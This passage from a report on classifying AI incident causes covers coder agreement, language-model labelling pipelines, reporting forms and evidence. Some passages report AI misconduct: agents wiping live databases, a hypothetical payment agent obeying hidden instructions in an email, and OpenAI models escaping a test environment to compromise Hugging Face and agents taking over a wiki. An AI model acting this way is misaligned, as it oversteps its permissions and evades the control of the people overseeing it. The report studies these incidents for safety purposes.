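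Better rules can improve agreement a great deal, as they did for the agent scheme of Li, Bahsoon and Chen. But a revision can also lower agreement on part of a scheme. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* reports two pilots of a scheme for classifying errors that contributed to deaths in surgery. After the researchers refined it, agreement improved on five of six measures, but kappa for "situational awareness" fell from 0.89 to 0.79. They would have missed this drop if they had retested only the fields that had caused trouble.

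**Multiple labels** remove the need to choose between the noise, the distraction and the forgotten reading, but they also make agreement easy to exaggerate. Suppose a scheme has 100 codes, one coder enters "limited data" and "poor oversight", and another enters only "limited data". They agree on 99% of the codes, but 50% is the more useful figure for most purposes, because they share only one of the two causes that either of them found.

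**Training.** O'Connor's aviators had two hours of practice with the codes. In earlier HFACS studies that reached acceptable agreement, coders had trained for 10 to 16 hours, and the 2015 review found higher reliability with more training. After ten hours of training, two coders in a study by Li and Harris agreed 88.8% of the time on average, with an average kappa of 0.67. O'Connor doubted that even extensive training would be enough for overlapping codes. It makes sense to repair the codebook first, because otherwise each new group of coders has to learn distinctions that the definitions don't support.

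In *A novel framework for human factors analysis and classification system*, a study of medical errors, two experts independently coded 180 reports and discussed every difference until they agreed. A third expert then reviewed the results. This would take too long for most incident databases. GMF coders initially needed 20 to 30 minutes per incident. At that rate, having a second person code 1,000 incidents would take about 330 to 500 hours, before any discussion. Double-coding a random sample of 200 would take 67 to 100 hours and would still show which categories confuse coders.

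### Choosing how much detail to record

CSET's *AI Incident Collection* recommends that people who gather incident data start with clear goals that support action. By that standard, merging two cause codes loses little if both would lead people to do the same thing. If they would lead to different actions, the scheme should keep both, but coders should use the finer codes only when there is enough evidence to tell them apart.

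How much disagreement is tolerable also depends on the decision. In the worked example, one can calculate how often the second coder gave the same label as the first:

| First coder's label | Second coder gave the same label |
|---|---|
| A1 | 67% |
| A2 | 67% |
| B | 80% |
| A (after merging) | 93% |

Agreement of 67% is enough for an engineer looking for past incidents to turn into tests, because a wrong label wastes only the few minutes it takes to read the record. A regulator deciding whether to require documentation of training data needs only A, and at 93% agreement can be fairly confident that another coder would say the same. A company choosing between buying more data and rebalancing the data it has does need to distinguish A1 from A2. It should examine its own system rather than rely on these labels, because a second coder would change a third of them.

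Coding fewer things can also improve agreement. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts apply HFACS to observations from operating theatres in two hospital systems. Kappa was about 0.64 in both. When the researchers looked only at preconditions, the level that includes teamwork and physical surroundings, kappa rose to 0.66 in one system and 0.73 in the other. These gains are modest, but if a database will only use one level, coding just that level also saves the work of coding the other three.

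Trends need the most caution. In the worked example, 20 incidents could be either A1 or A2. A coder who always chose A1 for these would record 55 incidents under A1, and one who always chose A2 would record only 35. A database that changed coders between one year and the next could therefore show a large fall in incidents caused by too little data, even if only the coder had changed. The total for A would be 75 in both years.

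## Can language models classify incident causes?

Having two people code every incident is too expensive for a large database, so some collections now use language models. A model can apply a new scheme to thousands of incidents without months of human work, but it has only the same incomplete articles that human coders use.

### From news report to label

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a model to code the contents of the AI Incident Database. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how an early version worked:

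1. The tool gathers all the raw reports of an incident.
2. A prompt gives them to Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The model summarises the incident, lists the harms, and assigns labels for the cause and the type of risk.
3. A second prompt contains only the list of harms, and the model rates their severity. Mylius left out the original reports here because commentary in them had contributed to wrong ratings.
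4. The tool stores each label with a short written reason. It also gives the incident a confidence rating, based on whether the reports contained enough information.
5. People spot-check the results and use the mistakes to improve the tool.

Early spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Mylius doesn't give a similar figure for causes. The model's stored reasons help checkers find errors but, like an agent's chain of thought, may not reflect how the model arrived at the label.

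The wording of the prompt affects how a language model classifies incidents. In an early trial on 17 incidents, reported in *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 sometimes invented categories despite instructions to use the listed ones. Its answers came closer to the researchers' own when the prompt spelled out the steps and gave examples.

The OECD also uses models to decide what counts as an incident in its monitor. It analyses about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removes those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event is given the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident is relabelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model,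 o3-mini, writes the summary and fills in the other fields from three articles, then checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

This process would work poorly for recording causes even if the monitor had a field for them. The model fills in the fields when an event enters the monitor, and new articles can be added to the event for only four days. Investigators usually take much longer to find a cause. If Toyooka publishes its findings on the bus crash, the monitor will probably treat the news as a separate event.

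In the OECD monitor, the model's explanation for a label sometimes contains more information about causes than the entry's fields do. One entry covers a health authority's warning about mushroom-identification apps. The explanation for the hazard label is that the apps rely on visual similarity and cannot detect toxins. This is a plausible failure mechanism, but none of the entry's fields records it.

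Other labels are doubtful. An OECD entry from June 2026 classifies a South Korean project to develop a robotic endoscope as a hazard, although its summary mentions no harm or malfunction. A person checking the list would probably remove the entry. The OECD's description of its method gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how common such entries are.

### The June 2026 pilot

MIT tested whether models could replace expert coders for its tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents. The sample had one incident from each of MIT's seven risk domains, plus one more from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the models and used no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating.

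MIT compared eight models with this consensus. The Anthropic models were Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using), Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

For schemes with ordered categories, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of the distance between the two ratings. A 1 against a 4 therefore counts nine times as heavily as a 1 against a 2. For the other schemes, MIT used the share of exact matches.

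| Scheme | Ratings | Agreement between the reviewers | Models with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (10 types of harm per incident) | Weighted kappa 0.31 | Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded the reviewers' agreement most clearly |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.56 | Four of the eight models scored below zero, worse than chance |
| Causal taxonomy | 30 (three facets per incident) | Exact match | Every model comfortably exceeded the reviewers' agreement |
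| Risk domain | 10 | Exact match | Most models were close to the reviewers' agreement, and only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it |
| Risk subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Models that fell short did so by about one incident |

The figure of 0.31 for severity is low, so a model could exceed it and still be unreliable.

To improve how the models assigned EU risk levels, MIT had Opus 4.6 examine their stated reasons, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. MIT tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five schemes.

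MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure self-consistency. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same rating 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku 4.5 was one of the three best models on severity. Self-consistency indicates how much the labels would change if somebody ran the pipeline again. It doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that misread an article the same way every time would score 100%.

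### Do models match expert coders?

MIT concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline, but its comparison favours the models. It scores a model by how often it agreed with the reviewers' consensus, but uses how often the reviewers agreed with each other as the baseline. Suppose two reviewers agree on 6 of 10 incidents and settle the other 4 through discussion, each time adopting one reviewer's answer. The baseline is 60%, but the average reviewer matches the consensus on 8 of 10. A model that matched the consensus on 7 would beat the baseline while doing worse than the average reviewer.

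Comparing reviewers with a consensus they helped to write would favour the reviewers instead. It is fairer to compare the model with each person's original labels, as Mengesha and colleagues did. Their coders and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether incidents fitted two questions, neither of which was about causes. One concerned damage or injury involving self-driving vehicles, and the other concerned chatbots and self-harm. On the overall decision, average kappa between the model and a person was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between two people. But on whether a vehicle incident involved the right kind of event, kappa was only 0.51 between the model and people, compared with 0.80 between people. Each question had only three or four human coders, and the researchers call the comparison a sanity check.

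MIT's sample of 10 incidents is also very small. If a model matches the consensus on 8 of 10, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The 100 severity ratings and 30 causal ratings come from the same 10 incidents, so they are less informative than the same number of ratings from separate incidents.

The revised prompt's success is weaker evidence still, because MIT tested the clarifications on the same incidents it used to write them. Suppose six prompts each give the right risk level 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one prompt got 8 or more out of 10 incidents right. Similar prompts make related errors, so the real chance would be lower, but the best score among several prompts still tends to overstate how good that prompt is. MIT plans to set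 aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks, which should help. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also revised a prompt after a first check fell short of the agreement they wanted.

The models may have done so well on the causal taxonomy because most incidents fall into the same categories. Among the 988 incidents with MIT labels in the AI Incident Database, a program that always answered "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment" would match 75% of the labels. If 2% of incidents are pre-deployment, a random sample of 10 has an 82% chance of containing none, so the pilot may not have tested the timing facet. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can identify failure mechanisms, because none of the taxonomy's facets records them.

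A larger study found models somewhat less reliable than people. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) coded what companies, regulators and others did after AI incidents. On a sample of 200, three human coders agreed 93% of the time on the actions and 90% on who took them. GPT-4 Turbo matched the human labels 87% of the time on the actions and 79% on who took them. Models will probably do worse on causes, because articles often omit the cause, while those that cover a response such as a company's apology normally mention it explicitly.

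The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the tracker's pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But its page *How is AI harming us?* warns that nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

The share of incidents classified in the EU's high-risk level fell from 35% in an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker to 26% in the current one. New incidents may explain some of the fall. But MIT had also planned to reclassify the whole database with a new model and the revised prompt, so the fall is not good evidence that AI incidents have become less risky.

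### Three models voting on 6,639 incidents

Using several models is a common way to reduce errors. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) vote on how to classify 6,639 incidents. They wanted to compare real incidents with the expert ranking from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. The models chose among 20 categories or marked an incident as out of scope. Some categories describe a mechanism, such as prompt injection, and others an outcome, such as misinformation.

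Precision is the share of incidents assigned to a category that belong in it. It ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", which covers attacks on the numerical representations that systems use for search. The models often confused this category with data poisoning. They also had trouble separating prompt injection from the exposure of hidden instructions (31% precision), because attackers often expose a system's instructions to write a better injection.

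Of the 6,639 incidents, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from the AIAAIC's summaries of news. All 323 direct checks of precision used the vulnerability records. Lambros and Wilson had no measurements for news, so they used a neutral assumption centred on 50%. The models' reliability on news is therefore unknown, although AI incident databases contain mostly news. It is probably lower than on vulnerability records, which are written by and for engineers and tend to describe the technical fault.

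One reviewer also labelled 1,200 incidents from their text alone, then saw the models' votes and chose a final label. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final label differed in only 553 incidents (46%), so the reviewer must have switched to the consensus in about 350. The reviewer may have been correcting real mistakes, or may have been too willing to accept the models' answer. A check could easily overstate a model's accuracy if people see its label before choosing their own.

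Errors on individual incidents had less effect on the overall ranking of categories. The study's baseline classifier ranked the categories by frequency in nearly the same order as the reviewer's final labels did (correlation 0.918, where 1 means an identical order). But about 38% of the incidents the reviewer labelled belonged in no category, and the classifier never used "out of scope", so its counts for some categories were too high even where their order was right.

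### Why agreement between models can mislead

If three models are each right on 80% of incidents and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right on about 90%. If they all make the same errors, the vote will be right on only 80%, even though the models always agree. Real models fall somewhere in between. They have learned from much of the same text, and in a vote they receive the same instructions and article.

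An error in a news article can mislead every model that classifies the incident from it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions a headline about an AI agent that had supposedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Ten models given only the news story would probably agree on the wrong cause.

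Models can also agree when the categories are unclear. In the OWASP scheme, a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three categories: misinformation, abuse of AI as a weapon, and getting past safety filters through video. Three models might choose the same one because of how the definitions are worded.

Using models from different developers probably reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. In *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), researchers used a model to label 10,134 failure reports about a generative AI tool and compared its labels with those from other developers' models. They treat agreement between the models as evidence that the labels are reliable, not that they match human judgment.

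### Models that code causes

Finding a cause is harder than applying a broad label. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) compares models' explanations of failures in cloud services with the known causes. In one case, users could not upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model attributed the failure to a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". This does little more than restate the symptom in technical language, but it could be mistaken for a cause in an incident database. Hallucination was the models' most common type of error, often because the incident summaries contained too little information. A better model might guess less often, but it still could not find a cause that the summary leaves out.

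Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 incidents involving AI agents and had models compare each record with the most detailed source the models could open, such as a company's own investigation. These checks led to corrections in 76 records, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two more records conflicted with their sources.

Models from two developers then independently chose a root cause for each incident from a list of 11. "Wrong target", for example, means the agent acted on the wrong database, file or recipient. "Unchecked authority" means it took a drastic step without the confirmation a human process would require. If several causes fitted, the models had to choose the one closest to the agent's decision. They disagreed on at least one label, not necessarily the root cause, for 134 incidents. A third developer's model settled most of these disagreements.

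One of the researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the assigned root cause every time. But when the third model relabelled 72 incidents without access to the earlier labels, it assigned the same root cause to only 55 of them (76%). The researcher may be a better judge than the model. Accepting a reasonable label is also easier than choosing the same one independently, especially when several causes are reasonable.

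Wang, Alam and colleagues also tested some of the reported causes by experiment. They rebuilt each incident offline in two versions, one with the hazard reported as the cause and one without it, and ran agents in both. In the incident where Replit's agent deleted a production database, that hazard was development work sharing a database with the live site. In the control version, the software tests used a temporary database. Agents based on five current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The result depends on the model, since one of the five, GPT-5.6-luna, wiped nothing in 60 further sessions.

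Such an experiment tests the claim, implied by a cause label, that the failure would not have happened without that cause. It shows that a shared database can lead an agent to delete live records, but it doesn't prove that this happened at Replit, because the researchers did not have the company's logs or the original agent.

In the main runs, 32 of the 108 replications gave statistically significant support to the reported cause, 23 gave weaker support, 51 produced no harm and two had no control. The researchers later reproduced the harm in 39 of the 51 by using older or weaker models or by making changes such as restoring a missing detail of the product. They could not reproduce it in the other 12, mostly because the reports omitted what had led the agent to the harmful step.

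Each replication costs $3.28, much less than an expert investigation. The method works best for agents that act through software, because researchers would find it far harder to recreate a physical setting such as a street in Toyooka.

### Dividing the work between models and people

The evidence supports using language models to label every incident on a few broad facets and to prepare material for people, but not to determine failure mechanisms from news reports alone.

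| Task | Work for models | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and grouping reports | Filter articles and suggest matching incidents | Confirm the matches and remove false entries |
| Broad facets, such as intent | Label every incident | Code a random sample without seeing the models' labels |
| Failure mechanism | Suggest possible causes with supporting passages, or enter "unknown" | Decide whether the evidence supports any of them |
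| Changes over time | Recode old and new incidents with the same model and prompt | Measure how errors differ between categories and years |

Grouping reports is a good task to share with a language model, because an editor can quickly accept or reject a suggested match. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) presents a method for linking new reports to existing incidents in the AI Incident Database, developed on 3,805 reports. The paper does not report a test of whether the method helps the database's editors in their daily work.

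People should concentrate on incidents about which models disagree, but also check a random sample of unanimous labels, because errors that the models share would otherwise go unnoticed. One person could also read all the tracker's pre-deployment incidents in a few days, since there are only about 32 (2% of 1,600). They would have to check a sample of the other incidents to find any pre-deployment ones that the model had missed.

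Language models may help most with classifying failure mechanisms by looking for better sources. An editor who is given a company's own investigation and the relevant passage can judge the cause in minutes. If there is no such source, "unknown" is a better entry than the models' most common guess.

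## Which reporting forms ask for causes, and what evidence do they need?

The company that built or ran an AI system usually has the best evidence of why it failed, and a reporting form is a way to request that evidence. Three recent forms have fields for causes, but they differ in who fills them in and whether the answer is a code or free text.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's form, which has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for reports to national regulators about AI systems that EU law treats as high-risk. Sidhu and colleagues propose another template.

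| | Perset and colleagues | European Commission | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Anyone, including users and people affected | Mainly the provider, or the organisation using the system | Developers, users and third parties, among others |
| Coded cause fields | "How is the AI system(s) related to the incident" (mandatory; six categories and "other") | None | "Suspected contributing factors" (mandatory; eight categories and "Unknown") |
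| Tick boxes with a short explanation | Links to training data, the model, wrongful use, or several interacting systems | None | None |
| Free text about the cause | Only to explain a selected category or box | "Likely causality"; the provider's preliminary findings; "possible root causes" in final reports | "Describe suspected contributing factors to the incident" |
| Dates | First known occurrence | Start, end and detection | Start, end and detection |
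| Stage at which the fault entered | No field | No field | No field |

The OECD's mandatory field has no "unknown" option. A passenger reporting the Toyooka bus crash would have to choose a link that nobody has established, or pick "other" and explain. The tick boxes have a similar problem, because an empty box for training data could mean that the data was sound or that the person reporting didn't know.

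Some of the OECD's categories also combine very different causes, and others overlap. A doctor accepting an AI tool's wrong treatment recommendation and someone using face recognition to spy on people both come under "overreliance and intentional misuse". Flawed training data is an example of "human error", and a self-driving car misreading a road signal is an example of a "direct cause". If flawed data made the car misread the signal, both categories apply, but not everyone will select both.

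On the Commission's form, companies choose the type of harm from a list but describe the cause in their own words. This leaves room for detail, but somebody has to code the answers before counting them.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also affects which causes get reported, because under it companies need not report harm that results from users' unexpected errors. A company therefore has to form a view of the cause before it decides whether to report. Statistics from these reports will probably understate user error, however good the form is.

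The template by Sidhu and colleagues would work best for the false gun alert at Kenwood High School. On the OECD's form, both the principal's mistake and the district's choice of who received alerts could be classed as "human error", because that category includes wrong configuration. The template has separate boxes for user behaviour and organisational context. Sidhu and colleagues also tell people to describe what the system did without explaining why, and to give suspected causes in a later field, so that investigators can revise the cause without rewriting the facts.

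The template has "known", "estimated" and "unknown" boxes for dates and the number of people affected, but not for each cause. A company that has confirmed a data fault and one that is guessing would both tick "Data issue" as a suspected factor. This conflicts with the researchers' own principle that people should mark how certain they are of their answers.

These forms also have no field for lifecycle stage, so they can miss when a cause arose. At Kenwood, every date on them would probably be 20 October 2025, although the district had decided earlier how to send out alerts.

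### Records that could identify the cause

A cause entered on a form is unverified until someone checks it against records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al.) lists the records that would help identify system, contextual and cognitive factors, and separates what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Type of record | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
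|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| System documentation and access | The exact version, links to public documentation, and settings that affect randomness | Training details, test results, a log of changes to each version, and secure access for rerunning the system |
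| Tool records | Each tool's name and version, what it let the agent do, and what access it required | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Suppose a company's purchasing agent pays an invoice into a fraudster's bank account. The payment alone doesn't show which of these three causes was responsible:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
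|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email | The activity log contains an email telling the agent to use the new account, and the agent then does so | A complete log of what the agent read contains no such instruction |
| A faulty model update | The change log shows a recent update, and the previous version pays the right account when given the same inputs | The previous version also pays the fraudster |
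| A faulty supplier database | The tool record shows that the database returned the fraudster's account number | The database returned the right number |

Investigators could not use a redacted log to rule out the email as a cause, because the missing part might contain the instruction. To test whether the update was a cause, they need the old version, its settings and the original inputs. They should run each version several times because a model's answers can vary. If only the new version obeys the hidden instruction, the email and the update are joint causes.

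This list is less useful for organisational causes, because an agent's logs cannot show, for example, why a company let the agent make payments without approval. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies also record changes to procedures, safeguards and oversight, and keep a time-stamped history of updates, permissions and decisions to deploy. This history would often be the best evidence of the stage at which a fault entered.

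### Privacy, trade secrets and liability

Activity logs can contain users' private messages, which is a good reason to delete them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for nothing to be stored. But some data faults that Sambasivan and colleagues studied took two to three years to appear, and such logs would be gone by then.

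Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a short period, and for longer when the use is riskier, such as financial decisions, or when an investigation begins. Removing personal details helps protect privacy, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover them, and that collecting less data can make it harder to trace what happened.

Trade secrets are a problem mainly when investigators need to rerun a system, which may require its private code or access to the model's internals. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. The public would then have to trust findings whose evidence it could not see, and regulators may lack the expertise to analyse that evidence. Publishing part of the data or regular trend reports would help somewhat.

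Companies also have legal reasons not to admit a cause. McGregor argues that collecting data on accidents and malfunctions is "politically challenging" because safety data can also be evidence in product liability cases. The European Commission's form ends with a statement that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly treats a report as "not an admission of wrongdoing" (quoted in Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, leaves open whether that principle will hold in practice.

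The statement on the Commission's form doesn't guarantee that a report will be kept out of court, so a company worried about lawsuits still has an incentive to blame users or describe the cause vaguely. If people who were harmed can also file reports, as the OECD's form allows, coders can at least see where the accounts differ.

Liability has not stopped all reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Hennis describes another OpenAI report, about agents that had taken over a German wiki, and doubts that the law required OpenAI to file it. But a report to a regulator helps people who code public databases only if somebody publishes its information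 about the cause.

Public evidence may improve faster for attacks than for accidents. McGregor points out that companies already work together on security problems, and considers this commercially easier than sharing data about their products' malfunctions.

### Reports filed before the cause is known

Companies may have to report within days, long before they finish investigating. The European Commission's guidance therefore allows an incomplete first report. On the draft form, companies mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the field for root causes applies only to final reports on serious incidents.

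The Commission published a separate EU template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The first report covers the known chain of events and the available evidence, and the root cause analysis can follow later. According to act legal, companies must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, but it implies that the template has no clear field for a report's status. Without one, a coder could easily mistake an initial guess about the cause for a finding.

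Incident databases could handle early reports by giving every cause code a date, a source and a status of "provisional", "confirmed" or "withdrawn". Coders would add new codes without deleting old ones, and the incident would keep the same number.

At Kenwood, for example, a coder could first have entered "model failure, confirmed" and left the reason for the false alarm as "unknown". After the inspector general's findings, the coder would add "integration failure, confirmed". The first code was correct but incomplete, so replacing it would lose information. By contrast, when a Swedish broadcaster found that human error, not an AI agent, had caused the deletion of a television season, a coder should have marked the original cause as withdrawn.

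Dated codes would also make trends easier to compare. If investigators usually need a year to identify a data fault, this year's incidents will have fewer data-fault codes than last year's, even if data faults are equally common. Analysts could avoid mistaking this delay for a decline by comparing the codes each incident had 12 months after it occurred.

A cause code can be revised later only if the evidence still exists. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company must inform the authorities before it changes a system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Examples include updating the software, overwriting training data and modifying logs. Having to notify the authorities first could delay an urgent repair, so companies should be ready to do so quickly and to keep a copy of the faulty version.

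### One standard or several?

McGregor's slides from NIST's May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents list "Common Data Fields" and "Naming Things" among the work still to do. They also recommend specifying whether an incident concerns security, safety or misuse. That would separate attacks and deliberate harm from accidents but would not give coders a shared vocabulary for failure mechanisms.

Sidhu and colleagues finished their paper after the workshop and still found that the proposed forms treat causes very differently. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists alignment with the OECD's framework as an aim. The two align little on causes so far, because the OECD uses categories and the Commission uses free text.

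Perset and colleagues argue for adopting a common framework now because aligning national systems later would be costly and inefficient. A common framework would also help countries learn from one another's incidents. If every country used the same code for a poor proxy, a fault that looked rare in each country might prove common overall.

Keeping several schemes also makes sense. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that proposed reporting systems have different and sometimes conflicting goals. Sidhu and colleagues point out that conflicting legal definitions cause difficulty because they determine what companies must do, but several taxonomies can coexist because they are used to answer different questions. An engineer may need to know that a model learned from a poor proxy, while a regulator may care more about why nobody tested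 it. A single list detailed enough for both would be long and harder to apply consistently.

The best compromise is to standardise the record but allow several schemes for coding it. Every form could require the system's version, the relevant dates, the report's status and a description of the evidence. Coders could then use the same record to look for the technical cause with GMF and the organisational cause with HFACS. Sidhu and colleagues similarly suggest machine-readable reports that others can label using finer taxonomies.

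A few broad cause boxes on every form, including "unknown", would allow basic comparisons without making the person filing the report diagnose the failure. Totals from different schemes would still not be comparable.
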